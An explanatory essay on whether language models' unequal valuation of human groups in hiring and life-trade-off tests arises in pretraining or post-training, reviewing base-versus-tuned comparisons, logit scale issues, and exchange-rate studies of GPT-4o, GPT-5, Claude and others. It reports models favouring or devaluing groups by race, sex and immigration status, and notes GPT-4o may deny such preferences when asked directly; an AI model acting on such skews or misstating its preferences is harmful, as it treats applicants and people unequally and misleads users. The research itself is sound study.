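# Whether language models' unequal valuation of human groups comes from pretraining or from post-training

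## Two explanations for unequal valuation, and how comparing base and tuned models tests them

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue the text it is given. Employers have begun to use these models to help screen job applicants, and researchers have tested whether a model's choices change when the researchers change only a person's race, sex, nationality or other group. The choices often change, and a systematic difference between groups is called a group valuation skew. A model is at parity if changing the stated group doesn't change its decision.

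Several chat models favour groups that people commonly see as disadvantaged. This is puzzling because people tend to favour their own group, including in what they write, and one would expect a model trained on human writing to do the same. When researchers made OpenAI's GPT-4o trade off lives in one country against lives in another, it valued American lives below those in several poorer countries. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, found that chat models pick women and Black candidates over otherwise identical men and white candidates, but penalise disabled candidates.

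A model's unequal valuation of human groups may come from the text developers first train it on, or from the later training that turns it into an assistant. Some developers release the model from both before and after that later training, so researchers can give the two versions the same test and compare the results.

### From web text to chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge corpus, much of it from the web. Meta pretrained Llama 2, for example, on 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). The result is a base model, which may respond to a question by answering it or by adding more questions, because web pages do both.

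Everything after that is post-training, and the result is a tuned model. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example answers and learns both format and manners from them. Touvron and colleagues print one example in which a user asks for a brutal roast with swearing. The assistant declines, saying that it is never acceptable to hurt someone's feelings on purpose, and offers constructive feedback instead.

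Preference tuning comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer uses many such judgements to fit a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the chat model to write answers that score well. If the raters are biased, the scores will tend to be biased in the same way. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model on the pairs without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt, scores each with a reward model or an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct, and pushes the model towards answers that score above the average for that prompt. Developers call training on automatic checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards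 (RLVR).

Safety training applies these same methods to harmful or prejudiced requests, paired with answers or ratings that show how to handle them. It can be a small part of post-training. In OLMo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI with open training data, 110,295 of the 2,152,112 SFT examples, about 5%, are for safety.

### Inheritance and overcorrection

Under the inheritance explanation, the base model already has the skew, which it learned from its pretraining text. The skew could be a prejudice against disadvantaged groups, learned from slurs and stereotypes on the web, or a preference for them, learned from charity appeals, campaigning journalism and university diversity statements. Either way, the explanation predicts that the base model ranks the groups in the same order as its tuned version.

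The overcorrection explanation holds that post-training against prejudice carries the model past parity, so that it favours the groups the training was meant to protect. If raters and example answers discourage any slight against a minority, but seldom discourage slights against the majority because these seldom come up, training pushes in only one direction and nothing in it makes the model stop at equal treatment. The explanation therefore predicts that post-training will raise the relative value the model places on the groups that the safety material covers. Calling this overcorrection doesn't settle whether the result is wrong, since someone who thinks past disadvantage deserves a counterweight could accept the explanation and approve of the result.

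Post-training could also create a skew in favour of a group that nobody set out to protect, as a side effect of its examples. Evidence that a skew arose in post-training is therefore not enough to show overcorrection.

### Five patterns in a matched pair

A matched pair is a base model and the tuned model made from it, both given the same test. Below, group A is one that has traditionally had the advantage, and group B is one that has not. Five possible results bear on the two explanations.

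| Base model | Tuned model | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | Same skew, same size | Inheritance |
| Weakly skewed | Same skew relative to everything else it weighs, but sharper choices | Inheritance, made more visible by tuning |
| Penalises B | At parity | An inherited prejudice that post-training removed without overshooting |
| Penalises B | Favours B | Overcorrection |
| At parity | Skewed | Post-training as the source; overcorrection if the skew favours a group the training was meant to protect |

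*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scores the expertise in models' output when a prompt names a demographic group and an occupation. Instruction tuning generally raised the scores but left the groups in much the same order, as we would expect if tuned models inherit unequal valuation from pretraining. There were exceptions, such as the tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, which scored lower than the base version when prompts named white people.

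*Monocultural Biases* (2026) compares the rates at which base and tuned models would call applicants back, and finds that tuning can nearly remove a bias. One demographic gap went from −7.1% in the base version of Gemma 3 to −0.2% in the tuned version, and from −6.5% to +1.0% in IBM's Granite 4. But tuning increased the preference for women in Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3 from 3.3% to 9.8%, and it shifted eight of ten models against older applicants. Developers probably don't wish to harm older workers, so the age result suggests that post-training can itself create skew and that it doesn't help every protected group.

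A model reduced to parity on one test can still be skewed on another. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports from earlier work that extra preference optimization reduced explicit bias but left implicit bias in place. For example, a model may treat two applicants alike when the prompt states their race, but differently when only their dialect indicates it.

The table's last row needs the most careful interpretation because a base model that seems to treat all groups alike may have no preference, or it may have one that is hard to detect because its answers are erratic. Distinguishing these cases requires a model of how the base model's choices are produced.

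### The sharpening problem

Economists and statisticians commonly describe a choice between two options with a formula of this kind:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(d/s), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here d is the preference gap, how much more the chooser values A than B, and s is the randomness of the choice. When d is zero, the probability is 50% whatever s is. When d is positive, the chooser picks A nearly every time if s is close to zero, but only slightly more than half the time if s is very large.

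For a language model, part of s is the temperature, which anyone can set. A model that must print "1" or "2" assigns each token a raw score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before it draws a token. If only those two tokens are possible, the probability of "1" is the sigmoid of the score difference divided by the temperature, which is the same formula as before. The rest of s comes from influences on the answer that the researcher's equation leaves out, such as the wording of a résumé or a prompt the model only partly understands.

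Suppose d is 0.2. At s = 2 the model chooses A 52.5% of the time, which would pass for parity in a small experiment. At s = 0.5 it chooses A 59.9% of the time, even though the preference gap is the same. Sharpening, where post-training only makes the model more decisive, would therefore look like a new bias. But raising d from 0.2 to 0.8 while s stays at 2 also gives 59.9%, so we can't tell from the choice rates whether post-training sharpened the model or widened its preference gap.

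A standard regression cannot separate d from s either. Researchers who study such choices fit a logit model, which estimates how much each attribute shifts the log-odds of selection, and its coefficient for the group is d/s. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* states that, in general, the data identify only the product of the scale (here 1/s) and the true weight.

Sociologists have faced the same problem. In *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, Allison (1999) analyzed what predicted promotion to associate professor among 301 male and 177 female biochemists. Each extra article appeared to raise a man's odds of promotion by about 8% and a woman's by about 4%, which looks like an injustice. But every coefficient in the women's equation was smaller than in the men's, as expected if unmeasured factors mattered more for women's careers. When Allison allowed the residual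 variance to differ between the sexes, the gap for articles was no longer statistically significant.

Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, generalised the warning: researchers cannot straightforwardly compare log-odds across groups, samples or points in time, even with identical variables in the equation, because the unobserved variation may differ. In her simulations, an attribute with a true coefficient of 1 was estimated at 0.61 on average when she left out a second strong influence unrelated to it. A base model and its tuned version are two such samples, and their randomness probably differs. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) used matched pairs to test how well models estimate people's views, and found that post-training cut the variance of the answers dramatically. It also found that post-training raised their systematic error, though it calls this soft evidence. Post-training can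 therefore lower s and also shift the centre of the answers, so a researcher has to allow for both.

The usual remedy is to divide by something. Randomness scales every coefficient in the same equation alike, so the ratio of two of them is free of s. Say the model chooses between job candidates, and a year of education has a true weight of 0.4. With invented numbers:

| | True group weight | True weight of a year's education | s | Fitted group coefficient | Fitted education coefficient | Group effect in years of education |
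|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Tuned, less random | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Tuned, stronger preference | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 |

Both tuned models have a group coefficient of 0.4, four times that of the base model. Dividing this coefficient by the coefficient for a year of education expresses the value of group membership in years of schooling. In one tuned model, that value is the same as in the base model, while in the other it is now two years. Economists call this ratio an exchange rate, or willingness to pay when the divisor is the coefficient for price.

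The ratio can change simply because the divisor changed. If post-training increases the weight a model gives to education, the group effect measured in years falls even when the group's own weight stays the same. The ratio also becomes huge and unstable when the divisor is close to zero. *Utility in Willingness to Pay Space* (Scarpa, Thiene and Train, 2008), a study of where people choose to go in the Alps, found that estimating the ratio directly fitted better and produced fewer absurdly large values than dividing one estimate by another. The same problem can arise with base models, since many of them barely respond to qualifications. In Wang and colleagues' hiring experiment, the weights on qualifications rose severalfold with tuning, so the demographic coefficients there need this correction.

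Sharpening cannot, however, reverse the sign of an effect, because dividing by a positive number never turns a minus into a plus. Allison states explicitly that a difference in residual spread cannot account for a difference in sign. If a base model reliably penalises a group and its tuned version reliably favours that group, then something other than decisiveness changed. Mood likewise holds that omitting influences unrelated to the measured ones changes neither an effect's direction nor its size relative to other effects in the same equation.

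Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, argue that the worry about hidden scale is usually misplaced, because it matters only if the researcher cares about the unobserved quantity behind the choice. If the choice itself is what counts, the difference between 52.5% and 59.9% is real and needs no correction. They are right about harm, since an applicant whom the model turns down loses the job either way. But they also say that the hidden quantity can be the true object of interest in models of discrete choice, where a utility gap lies behind each decision. This exception applies to the question of where a skew comes from, which depends on whether post-training changed d or only uncovered it.

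### What a base model can and cannot show

Base models follow instructions poorly, so a test built on instructions may measure how well a model follows them. Wang and colleagues had to leave out one base model, Qwen2.5-3B, because it needed too many retries to give a valid answer. Even when a model's answers are valid, the content of the prompt may have little effect on them.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines hints in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, rather than demographic groups. Four of five base models changed their answers under such hints in only about 0.2% to 4% as many cases as their tuned counterparts. Behaviour alone would suggest that the susceptibility came from tuning. But the base models already had a faint internal trace of it, which tuning strengthened three- to fivefold and reorganised. The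 paper acknowledges that post-training may also have changed how models use context in general. By analogy, a base model with no measurable group skew may still have learned the associations that underlie a tuned model's skew.

Prompt format also confounds the comparison, because researchers often word the test differently for the two models. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) uses a cleaner design. It runs the base model on a plain completion prompt, the tuned model on that same prompt, and the tuned model again in its normal chat format. Comparing the first two runs isolates the effect of tuning, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of format. However, tuned models can perform poorly on prompts meant for base models. The tuned Mistral 7B gave usable answers to the completion prompt only 78.3% of the time.

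A base model may already reflect some post-training, because developers may mix instructions and worked answers into pretraining, and web pages collected since 2022 contain a good deal of chatbot output. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 report states that the company used earlier tuned models to filter and balance the model's pretraining data and to write some of it. A skew in that base model could therefore come from the post-training of earlier models. This contamination weakens the case for inheritance when base and tuned models share a skew. It cannot explain the gap when the base model is at parity and the tuned one is not, because it would if anything have narrowed that gap.

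Even a perfectly matched pair of base and tuned models tests all of post-training at once, so it cannot show whether SFT, preference tuning or safety data caused a difference. Separating their effects requires the model from each stage, which few developers release. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) located units inside OLMo 3 that carry social bias, found that their distribution was nearly unchanged from step 100 of post-training to the final step 400, and inferred that models learn bias mostly in pretraining. That inference is weakly supported because the comparison did not include the base model and would miss any change before step 100.

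In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) compared the base version of OLMo 3 7B with the versions after each stage of post-training. They had each version write short life stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the workers' gender, and used a second model to classify the gender each story implied. Relative to the base model, the odds that a story implied a woman were 2.31 times as high after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after RLVR. Most of the shift seems to occur during SFT, but the prompt also changed at that point and may explain part of the increase. The base model continued an unfinished first-person description, while the tuned versions followed an instruction. This difference does not affect comparisons among the tuned versions, where the odds also rose from SFT to DPO and from DPO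 to RLVR.

The odds of a woman appearing in the stories rose across occupations, but copying word frequencies from the SFT corpus would not produce this result. The corpus has only 7.7% more female than male words, and its mentions of most of the 15 occupations lean male. Sharpening alone does not fit well either, because it should have made the stories about male-dominated jobs more male. Some jobs remained more female than others, in the same order as before, so a single model can evidently keep an inherited stereotype while acquiring a new leaning.

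### Parity and human behaviour as yardsticks

Whether a model has gone too far depends on the benchmark. One benchmark is parity, meaning that the stated group does not change the decision. Another is human behaviour, and people's decisions do vary by group. Wang and colleagues take their human benchmark from a meta-analysis by Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert of 169 experiments in which researchers sent employers applications that differed only in the applicant's group. Black applicants received 0.68 times as many positive responses as equally qualified white applicants, disabled applicants 0.59 times as many as non-disabled applicants, and women 1.04 times as many as men.

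A model that treats Black and white candidates exactly alike satisfies parity but differs from employers by about a third, while one that favours women by 4% matches employers but fails parity. So the claims that a model "reverses human discrimination" and that it "discriminates" can both be true, and neither implies the other. Overcorrection means going past equal treatment, so it is a claim about parity. Inheritance should be judged by comparing the model with what people write rather than with how they act, because an employer who would never write anything against Black applicants may still fail to call them back.

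Gadhia and colleagues also compare the models' output with the actual workforce. In nearly all of the 84 occupations they first examined, even the base model made a higher share of its characters women than United States labour statistics record. If 80% of the people in some job are men, a model that makes half its characters women represents the sexes equally but does not reflect the actual workforce.

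## Exchange rates between lives in GPT-4o and later models

The source of the skew drew wide attention after *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, February 2025) estimated how many lives in one country GPT-4o treats as equal to one life in another. The paper reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous blogger, reads the paper's chart as showing that GPT-4o values one Nigerian life at roughly 20 American lives. The countries, from most to least valued, are Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. This is close to the order from poorest to richest, so the model may have favoured whoever seemed to need help more.

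### From forced choices to a rate

GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly, so Mazeika and colleagues inferred them from many choices. Each prompt describes two states of the world and asks which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. For example, 600 Christians recover from a terminal illness in one state, and 500 Muslims do in the other. For most experiments, the team asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1.0. They also asked it in both orders, because some models choose the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. The team treats this as indifference, and averaging over the two orders turns it into a 50–50 split.

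The next step converts the choices into utilities, which are numbers that place all the outcomes on one scale. The team used a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Like the sigmoid, it rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two averages are the same. A program finds the averages and variances that best reproduce the model's choices, then runs more comparisons, focusing on pairs of outcomes that have seldom been compared and have similar utilities.

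Nothing in this step requires that saving more people be better than saving fewer, because "10 people from Japan" and "20 people from Japan" enter as separate outcomes. The team adds that structure afterwards by fitting a curve to each group:

U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of people saved. Since ln 1 = 0, b is the utility of saving one person. The slope a measures how much utility rises as N grows. Because the curve is logarithmic, going from 1 person to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. The team left out any group whose curve fitted badly (a mean squared error above 0.05).

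An exchange rate comes from setting two groups' curves equal, a₁ ln N₁ + b₁ = a₂ ln N₂ + b₂, and solving for N₁ or N₂. If both curves have the same slope a, one life in group 1 is worth exp((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives in group 2. The table gives this rate for two imaginary models with the same utility gap between the groups, with every variance set to 1.

| Slope a | Gap b₁ − b₂ | Picks group 1 when numbers are equal | Picks ten people over one in the same group | Group 2 lives equal to one group 1 life |
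|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 66% | 63% | 20 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 66% | 84% | 2.7 |

Both models favour group 1 two times out of three when the numbers are equal, which is a clear but moderate preference. The first model has an exchange rate of 20 to 1 because the number of people saved barely affects its choices. When it can save either ten people or one person from the same group, it picks the one person 37% of the time. An extreme exchange rate can therefore reflect a strong preference for a group or a weak response to the number of people saved, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

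The exponential also magnifies small errors. At a slope of 0.2, a gap of 0.5 gives a rate of 12 and a gap of 0.7 gives 33. When the slopes differ, the rate also depends on the number of lives compared. If the gap is still 0.6 but the slope is 0.2 for group 1 and 0.3 for group 2, one life in group 1 equals 7.4 in group 2, while 100 lives in group 1 equal only 159, or 1.6 each. The underlying utilities are noisy too. A critic who reran the code found that it sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000, which the lead author attributed to the program sampling only some of the possible pairs.

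The exchange rate depends on the ratio (b₁ − b₂)/a, so it would not change if post-training only made choices less random. But post-training probably also makes a model more sensitive to numbers, which would move the rate towards 1. A researcher comparing base and tuned models would therefore have to report the slope, a, and the gap, b₁ − b₂, as well as the rate.

### Race, sex and immigration status in newer models

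In October 2025 Arctotherium published results from the same kind of experiment on newer models and new categories. Most of the models valued white people, men and law enforcers below other groups. Only Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's xAI, was roughly egalitarian. The other models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2. A follow-up in November also found unequal valuation by political affiliation.

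The race results, which again concerned recovery from terminal illness, were as lopsided as GPT-4o's ranking of countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued one Black life at 8 white lives and one South Asian life at 18. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were about 12.5 and 17. GPT-5 instead valued all the non-white groups almost equally, and white people at a twentieth as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 had results similar to GPT-5's.

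Differences by sex were smaller. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued one woman at about 1.5 men, although the figure for GPT-5 Mini was 4.35. Some models valued non-binary people more than either.

The immigration results were the most extreme and the least uniform. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued undocumented immigrants more than 40 times as highly as native-born Americans and roughly 7,000 times as highly as agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. GPT-5 valued most kinds of immigrant two to three times as highly as native-born Americans. DeepSeek V3.1 instead valued native-born Americans 6.5 times as highly as immigrants.

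The categories included both "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", two names for the same people. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest of all the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second to last, above only ICE agents. Since "illegal aliens" ranked below native-born Americans, the published ratios imply a gap of more than 40 to 1 between the two names. The implied gap in GPT-5 is about 11 to 1. These ratios therefore can't measure only the value that a model places on a group of people.

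The blogger thinks Grok's near-equal valuation of groups was deliberate, because it matches Musk's stated opinions, and that the other developers did not intend their models' exchange rates. The blogger argues that some of those developers' employees may think white people or men matter less, but that few would endorse ratios of 20 to 1, and the companies surely wouldn't. This is a guess about motives, with no evidence from the training of any of these models. Even if it is right, an unintended skew could come from web text used in pretraining or from post-training that went further than intended.

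### What the prompts measure

The original prompt has the model choose which state of the world it prefers, without stating that choosing one group means letting the other die. The critic who reran the code argued that a model may therefore treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one. News that someone in Nigeria recovered from malaria is simply good, because malaria is common there. The same news about someone in the United States also implies that an American caught malaria, which might point to an outbreak. Somebody could prefer the Nigerian news without valuing American lives less.

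The critic tested this by stating the cost of each choice. Option A would now have 600 Christians recovering and 500 Muslims dying, and option B the reverse. GPT-4o's rates fell sharply. (The first and last rows below come from dividing the rates that the critic reported.)

| GPT-4o's rate | Original wording | Cost of each choice stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Nigerian life | 11.7 | 2.0 |
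| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Christian lives per Muslim life | 9.4 | 1.8 |

The rerun did not reproduce the size of the published exchange rates, even with the original wording. Mazeika and colleagues had found rates of about 10 American lives per Japanese life and about 10 Christian lives per atheist life.

The lead author replied that the team had meant the options to describe states of the world relative to a baseline, so a prompt that also mentions deaths describes different states and should produce different utilities. The actual prompts mentioned only terminal illness, which kills people everywhere, and not malaria. The lead author also said that adding "who would otherwise die" had not changed the magnitudes much, and that this wording clearly implies a choice between the groups. The critic answered that, judging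 by the released code, the published chart came from prompts without those words.

In ordinary speech, valuing one life at 20 others means being willing to let the 20 die to save the one, and the critic's wording comes closer to testing that. Under that wording, GPT-4o prefers Nigerians to Americans by about 2 to 1. But the countries and religions kept their order. The news explanation also works better for countries than for race, because it is hard to see why a white patient's recovery would imply bad news that a Black patient's wouldn't. The critic's rerun didn't cover race.

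The team's robustness checks don't settle the matter. They translated the prompts into several languages, changed the punctuation and option labels, and rephrased the question, and the resulting utilities correlated strongly. But none of those changes specified what happens to the group the model doesn't choose. A strong correlation is also compatible with very different exchange rates. If a change in wording halved the utility gap between two groups and changed nothing else, the utilities across all outcomes would still correlate strongly, but an exchange rate of 20 would drop to 4.5.

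Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, objected to the forced choice itself. They showed that adding or removing a neutral option can make a model's preferences look very different, and that GPT-4o valued lives equally when it could choose a neutral answer. Averaging over both orders partly answers this objection, because a model with no leaning would end up at 50–50 and get a rate of 1. But a forced choice can still make a tie-breaker look like a valuation, especially when the slope is low, just as a person who thinks two charities equally deserving may still give to the same one every time.

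Tie-breakers matter in practice because an employer with one vacancy can't hire both candidates. They also matter for finding the source of a skew. Chat models learn in post-training to affirm that all lives have equal worth, so a neutral answer may only reflect that training. Forcing a choice could expose an underlying leaning, whether it came from web text or another part of post-training.

In the same exchange, the lead author said that the rates move much closer to 1 when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and compared the two results to quick and deliberate judgement in people. The lead author also accepted that the models have no single utility function that holds in every context. The effect of reasoning is fairly reassuring about harm, since a system that makes decisions about lives would probably reason first, although a hospital or an army in a hurry might use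 a faster model that doesn't. It is weaker evidence about where the preference in the quick answers came from. Reasoning may let a model apply a principle of equality it learned in post-training, and that could hide a skew from pretraining as easily as one from post-training.

### How stable the choices are

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, measured how much a little context changes such choices. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two groups of one to ten people they would rather save from death. The groups differed in sex, age, wealth, handedness or nationality (American or Nigerian). They then added a cue favouring one group, such as a sentence in which the user says they would personally prefer to save it, and separately the same cue favouring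 the other group.

The cues shifted the choice rate by 15 percentage points on average, while rerunning the unchanged test shifted it by 1.1. For example, the imaginary model with a slope of 0.2 picks group 1 in 66% of equal-sized choices and has an exchange rate of 20 to 1. If a cue lowered that 66% by 15 points without changing the slope, the exchange rate would fall nearly to 1 to 1, while a 15-point increase would raise it to around 500 to 1.

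Blandfort and colleagues found that in 44% of the cases where a model showed no detectable preference without a cue, it was significantly easier to push in one direction than the other. So a neutral result on a prompt without a cue is weak evidence that a model, whether base or tuned, has no leaning.

Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect. On the life-saving task, this was true of 17.7% of the significant effects, and of 75% of those for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. A sentence urging the model to favour a group may trigger a response to prejudice or manipulation learned in safety training, so that the model favours the group less than it would have without the cue. That would be a small-scale version of overcorrection. However, the experiment doesn't test this explanation, and DeepSeek V3.2, which also went through post-training, almost never reacted this way.

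Reasoning weakened the effect of social pressure, such as a user's stated preference or an emotional appeal, but it greatly strengthened the effect of showing the model three example choices that favoured one group. Even if reasoning brings exchange rates closer to 1 on a prompt without added context, it may not do so on a prompt full of past decisions, which a model might see in a real workplace.

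In the *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika works, applies a related method to more recent models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Its country comparisons cover only which country's growing influence a model would welcome more and which country it trusts more to be a force for good. They don't update the figures on lives, because a model could distrust a government and still value its citizens' lives as highly as anyone's.

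The dashboard's scores also can't be converted into lives, because the questions never vary a quantity, which would be needed to estimate how much each additional life changes a score. The scores are Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means that the model picks one country over the other with odds of 10 to 1. The Center for AI Safety ran the models with their thinking mode off but asked for a brief reason before each choice.

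### Clues about the source

All of these results come from post-trained models. Mazeika and colleagues list chat models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o, for most of their experiments, and the later tests also used chat models. None of these studies compares a base model with its post-trained version, so the exchange rates can't directly show whether the skew existed before post-training.

The missing comparison looks feasible, because the developers of several models on that list, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, have released the base versions. It would need a prompt that a base model can complete naturally and a model large enough to have consistent preferences. In the original study, fewer than 1% of the largest models' preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), while smaller models had far more. The researcher would also need to check that the base model's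 answers depend on the numbers at all, since otherwise its exchange rates would mean little.

Without that test, one indirect clue is that models from different developers resemble each other. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models are more alike, and they suggest overlapping pretraining data as the reason. This would favour pretraining as the source of the unequal valuations. DeepSeek V3.1 also has nearly the same racial ranking as GPT-5, which seems to support this explanation, since a Chinese company presumably has different ideas about American race relations. But Mazeika and colleagues measured similarity across a wide range of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, so models could have similar utilities overall without valuing human groups similarly. Developers also use similar post-training methods, and some train on text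 that other companies' chatbots wrote, so a skew that began in one company's post-training could spread to other companies' models.

If anything, GPT-5's racial ranking points the other way. Web text doesn't describe Black, South Asian and East Asian people in equally flattering terms, so a model that had only absorbed it should value them somewhat differently. GPT-5 valued all the non-white groups almost equally and put only white people far below, which is roughly what the overcorrection explanation predicts. This isn't proof, because the phrase "white people" may have unusual associations on the web, where writers often don't mention that a person is white unless race is the subject.

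Grok 4 Fast is egalitarian, so a skew of this kind is avoidable. If xAI did this on purpose, it could have changed the pretraining text, the post-training or both. Even if post-training made Grok egalitarian, that would show only that post-training can remove a skew, which it could do whether the skew came from pretraining or post-training.

Mazeika and colleagues showed that a modest amount of supervised fine-tuning can change these preferences. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having a larger model answer as people with profiles drawn from US census data, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,196 questions to match the assembly's choices. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The much larger post-training of a commercial model could therefore easily create or erase a preference. If a chat model still has a skew inherited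 from pretraining, that is because post-training didn't counteract it strongly enough.

The gap between how models value "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" is perhaps the best clue, because both phrases describe the same people. On the web, sympathetic articles tend to use the first phrase and hostile ones the second, so a base model could learn the difference from which words occur together. If connotation drives the results more generally, a model should also value "Americans of German descent" well above "white people". But post-training could teach the same distinction, since raters may mark down answers that say "illegal aliens" and SFT examples are likely to avoid the phrase. Testing both phrases on a base model and its tuned version would separate these explanations better than ranking more chat models, because a gap already present in the base model could not have come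 from its own post-training.

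## In-group favour in models trained only on web text

The inheritance explanation assumes that a model trained to predict human text also picks up human group bias. People tend to favour any group they belong to (their in-group), even when the grouping is trivial. Psychologists have produced discrimination between strangers by dividing them according to whether they prefer Klee's or Kandinsky's paintings. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested 77 language models for a similar tendency and found it in nearly all the base models.

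The favour that Hu and colleagues measured attaches to the word "we", not to any particular nation, race or sex. Their result therefore doesn't show that base models favour Westerners, even though Westerners probably wrote most of the English text on the web. Without evidence of that preference, GPT-4o's ranking of American lives last doesn't show that post-training reversed the order.

### Completing "We are" and "They are"

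Hu and colleagues prompted each base model with only the words "We are" or "They are" and let it continue for up to 50 tokens. They threw out very short and repetitive sentences and kept generating until they had at least 1,000 sentences for each prompt. A separate model, trained to judge the sentiment of tweets, then labelled every sentence positive, neutral or negative.

The team calculated two odds ratios from these labels. In-group solidarity is the odds that a "We are" sentence is positive, divided by the same odds for a "They are" sentence. Out-group hostility is the odds that a "They are" sentence is negative, divided by the same odds for a "We are" sentence. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The calculation also adjusts for sentence length and vocabulary variety.

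Across the 56 models that could complete the bare phrases, most of them base models, solidarity was 1.93 and hostility was 2.15. If a third of a model's "They are" sentences were positive, a solidarity of 1.93 would mean that about 49% of its "We are" sentences were positive. Only four models showed no significant solidarity and only six showed no significant hostility, and most of these exceptions were instruction-tuned.

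The team applied the same procedure to sentences from four web corpora. The human-written text had a solidarity of 1.68 and a hostility of 1.70, so the models were roughly as biased as the kind of text they learned from, though some were far more hostile. Hostility reached 8.42 in Google's base Gemma 7B and 7.90 in Meta's first 13-billion-parameter Llama, while no corpus exceeded 2.21, so a base model evidently doesn't always reproduce the average of web text.

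Similar numbers in models and text don't prove that the text caused the bias, so Hu and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the training text. They further trained models from three families, including OpenAI's early GPT-2, on tweets by US Republicans or Democrats. This training was plain next-token prediction, as in pretraining, with no human ratings. Solidarity rose from 1.86 to 4.61 and hostility from 1.83 to 6.50.

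They then repeated the training on the smallest GPT-2 after filtering the tweets. Removing half of the positive "we" sentences or half of the negative "they" sentences made little difference. Removing all of both kinds reduced the bias to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below it, with solidarity close to 1. This is good evidence that a model learns the bias from sentences that express it, at least when the model is small and the text comes last in training. *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, a commentary on the study, explains more generally that training rewards a model for predicting likely words, whether or not the text is true, so the model is likely to absorb the text's prejudices.

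### Whether tuning reduces the bias

Tuned models had lower ratios, and Hu and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback could reduce the bias. GPT-4 was almost exactly at parity, with ratios of 1.04 for solidarity and 1.00 for hostility. But the team used a different prompt for tuned models, because a chat model given only "We are" tends to answer that the message got cut off. They gave these models a random sentence from the web and asked for a new sentence beginning with "We are" or "They are".

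The change of prompt may account for much of the apparent improvement. The preprint that Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) released under the same title gives results for single models, and the tuned Gemma 7B could handle both prompts:

| Model | Prompt | In-group solidarity | Out-group hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, base | Bare phrase | 1.52 | 8.42 |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | Bare phrase | 0.94 | 8.66 |
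| Gemma 7B, tuned | Web sentence and instruction | 1.32 | 1.27 |

On the same prompt, tuning removed Gemma's solidarity but did not change its hostility. Changing the prompt then cut the tuned model's hostility from 8.66 to 1.27. If the team had compared only the untuned model on the original prompt with the tuned model on the new one, tuning would have seemed to remove nearly all the hostility.

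Nine pairs of base and instruction-tuned models allow a fairer comparison, because both versions completed the bare phrases. Tuning lowered hostility in seven pairs and raised it in two, and had no consistent effect on solidarity. The drop was clearest in BLOOM, an open multilingual model, where all four tuned versions had lower hostility than their base versions. These models were tuned to follow instructions but had no preference tuning, so they provide little evidence about the main cause proposed in the overcorrection explanation.

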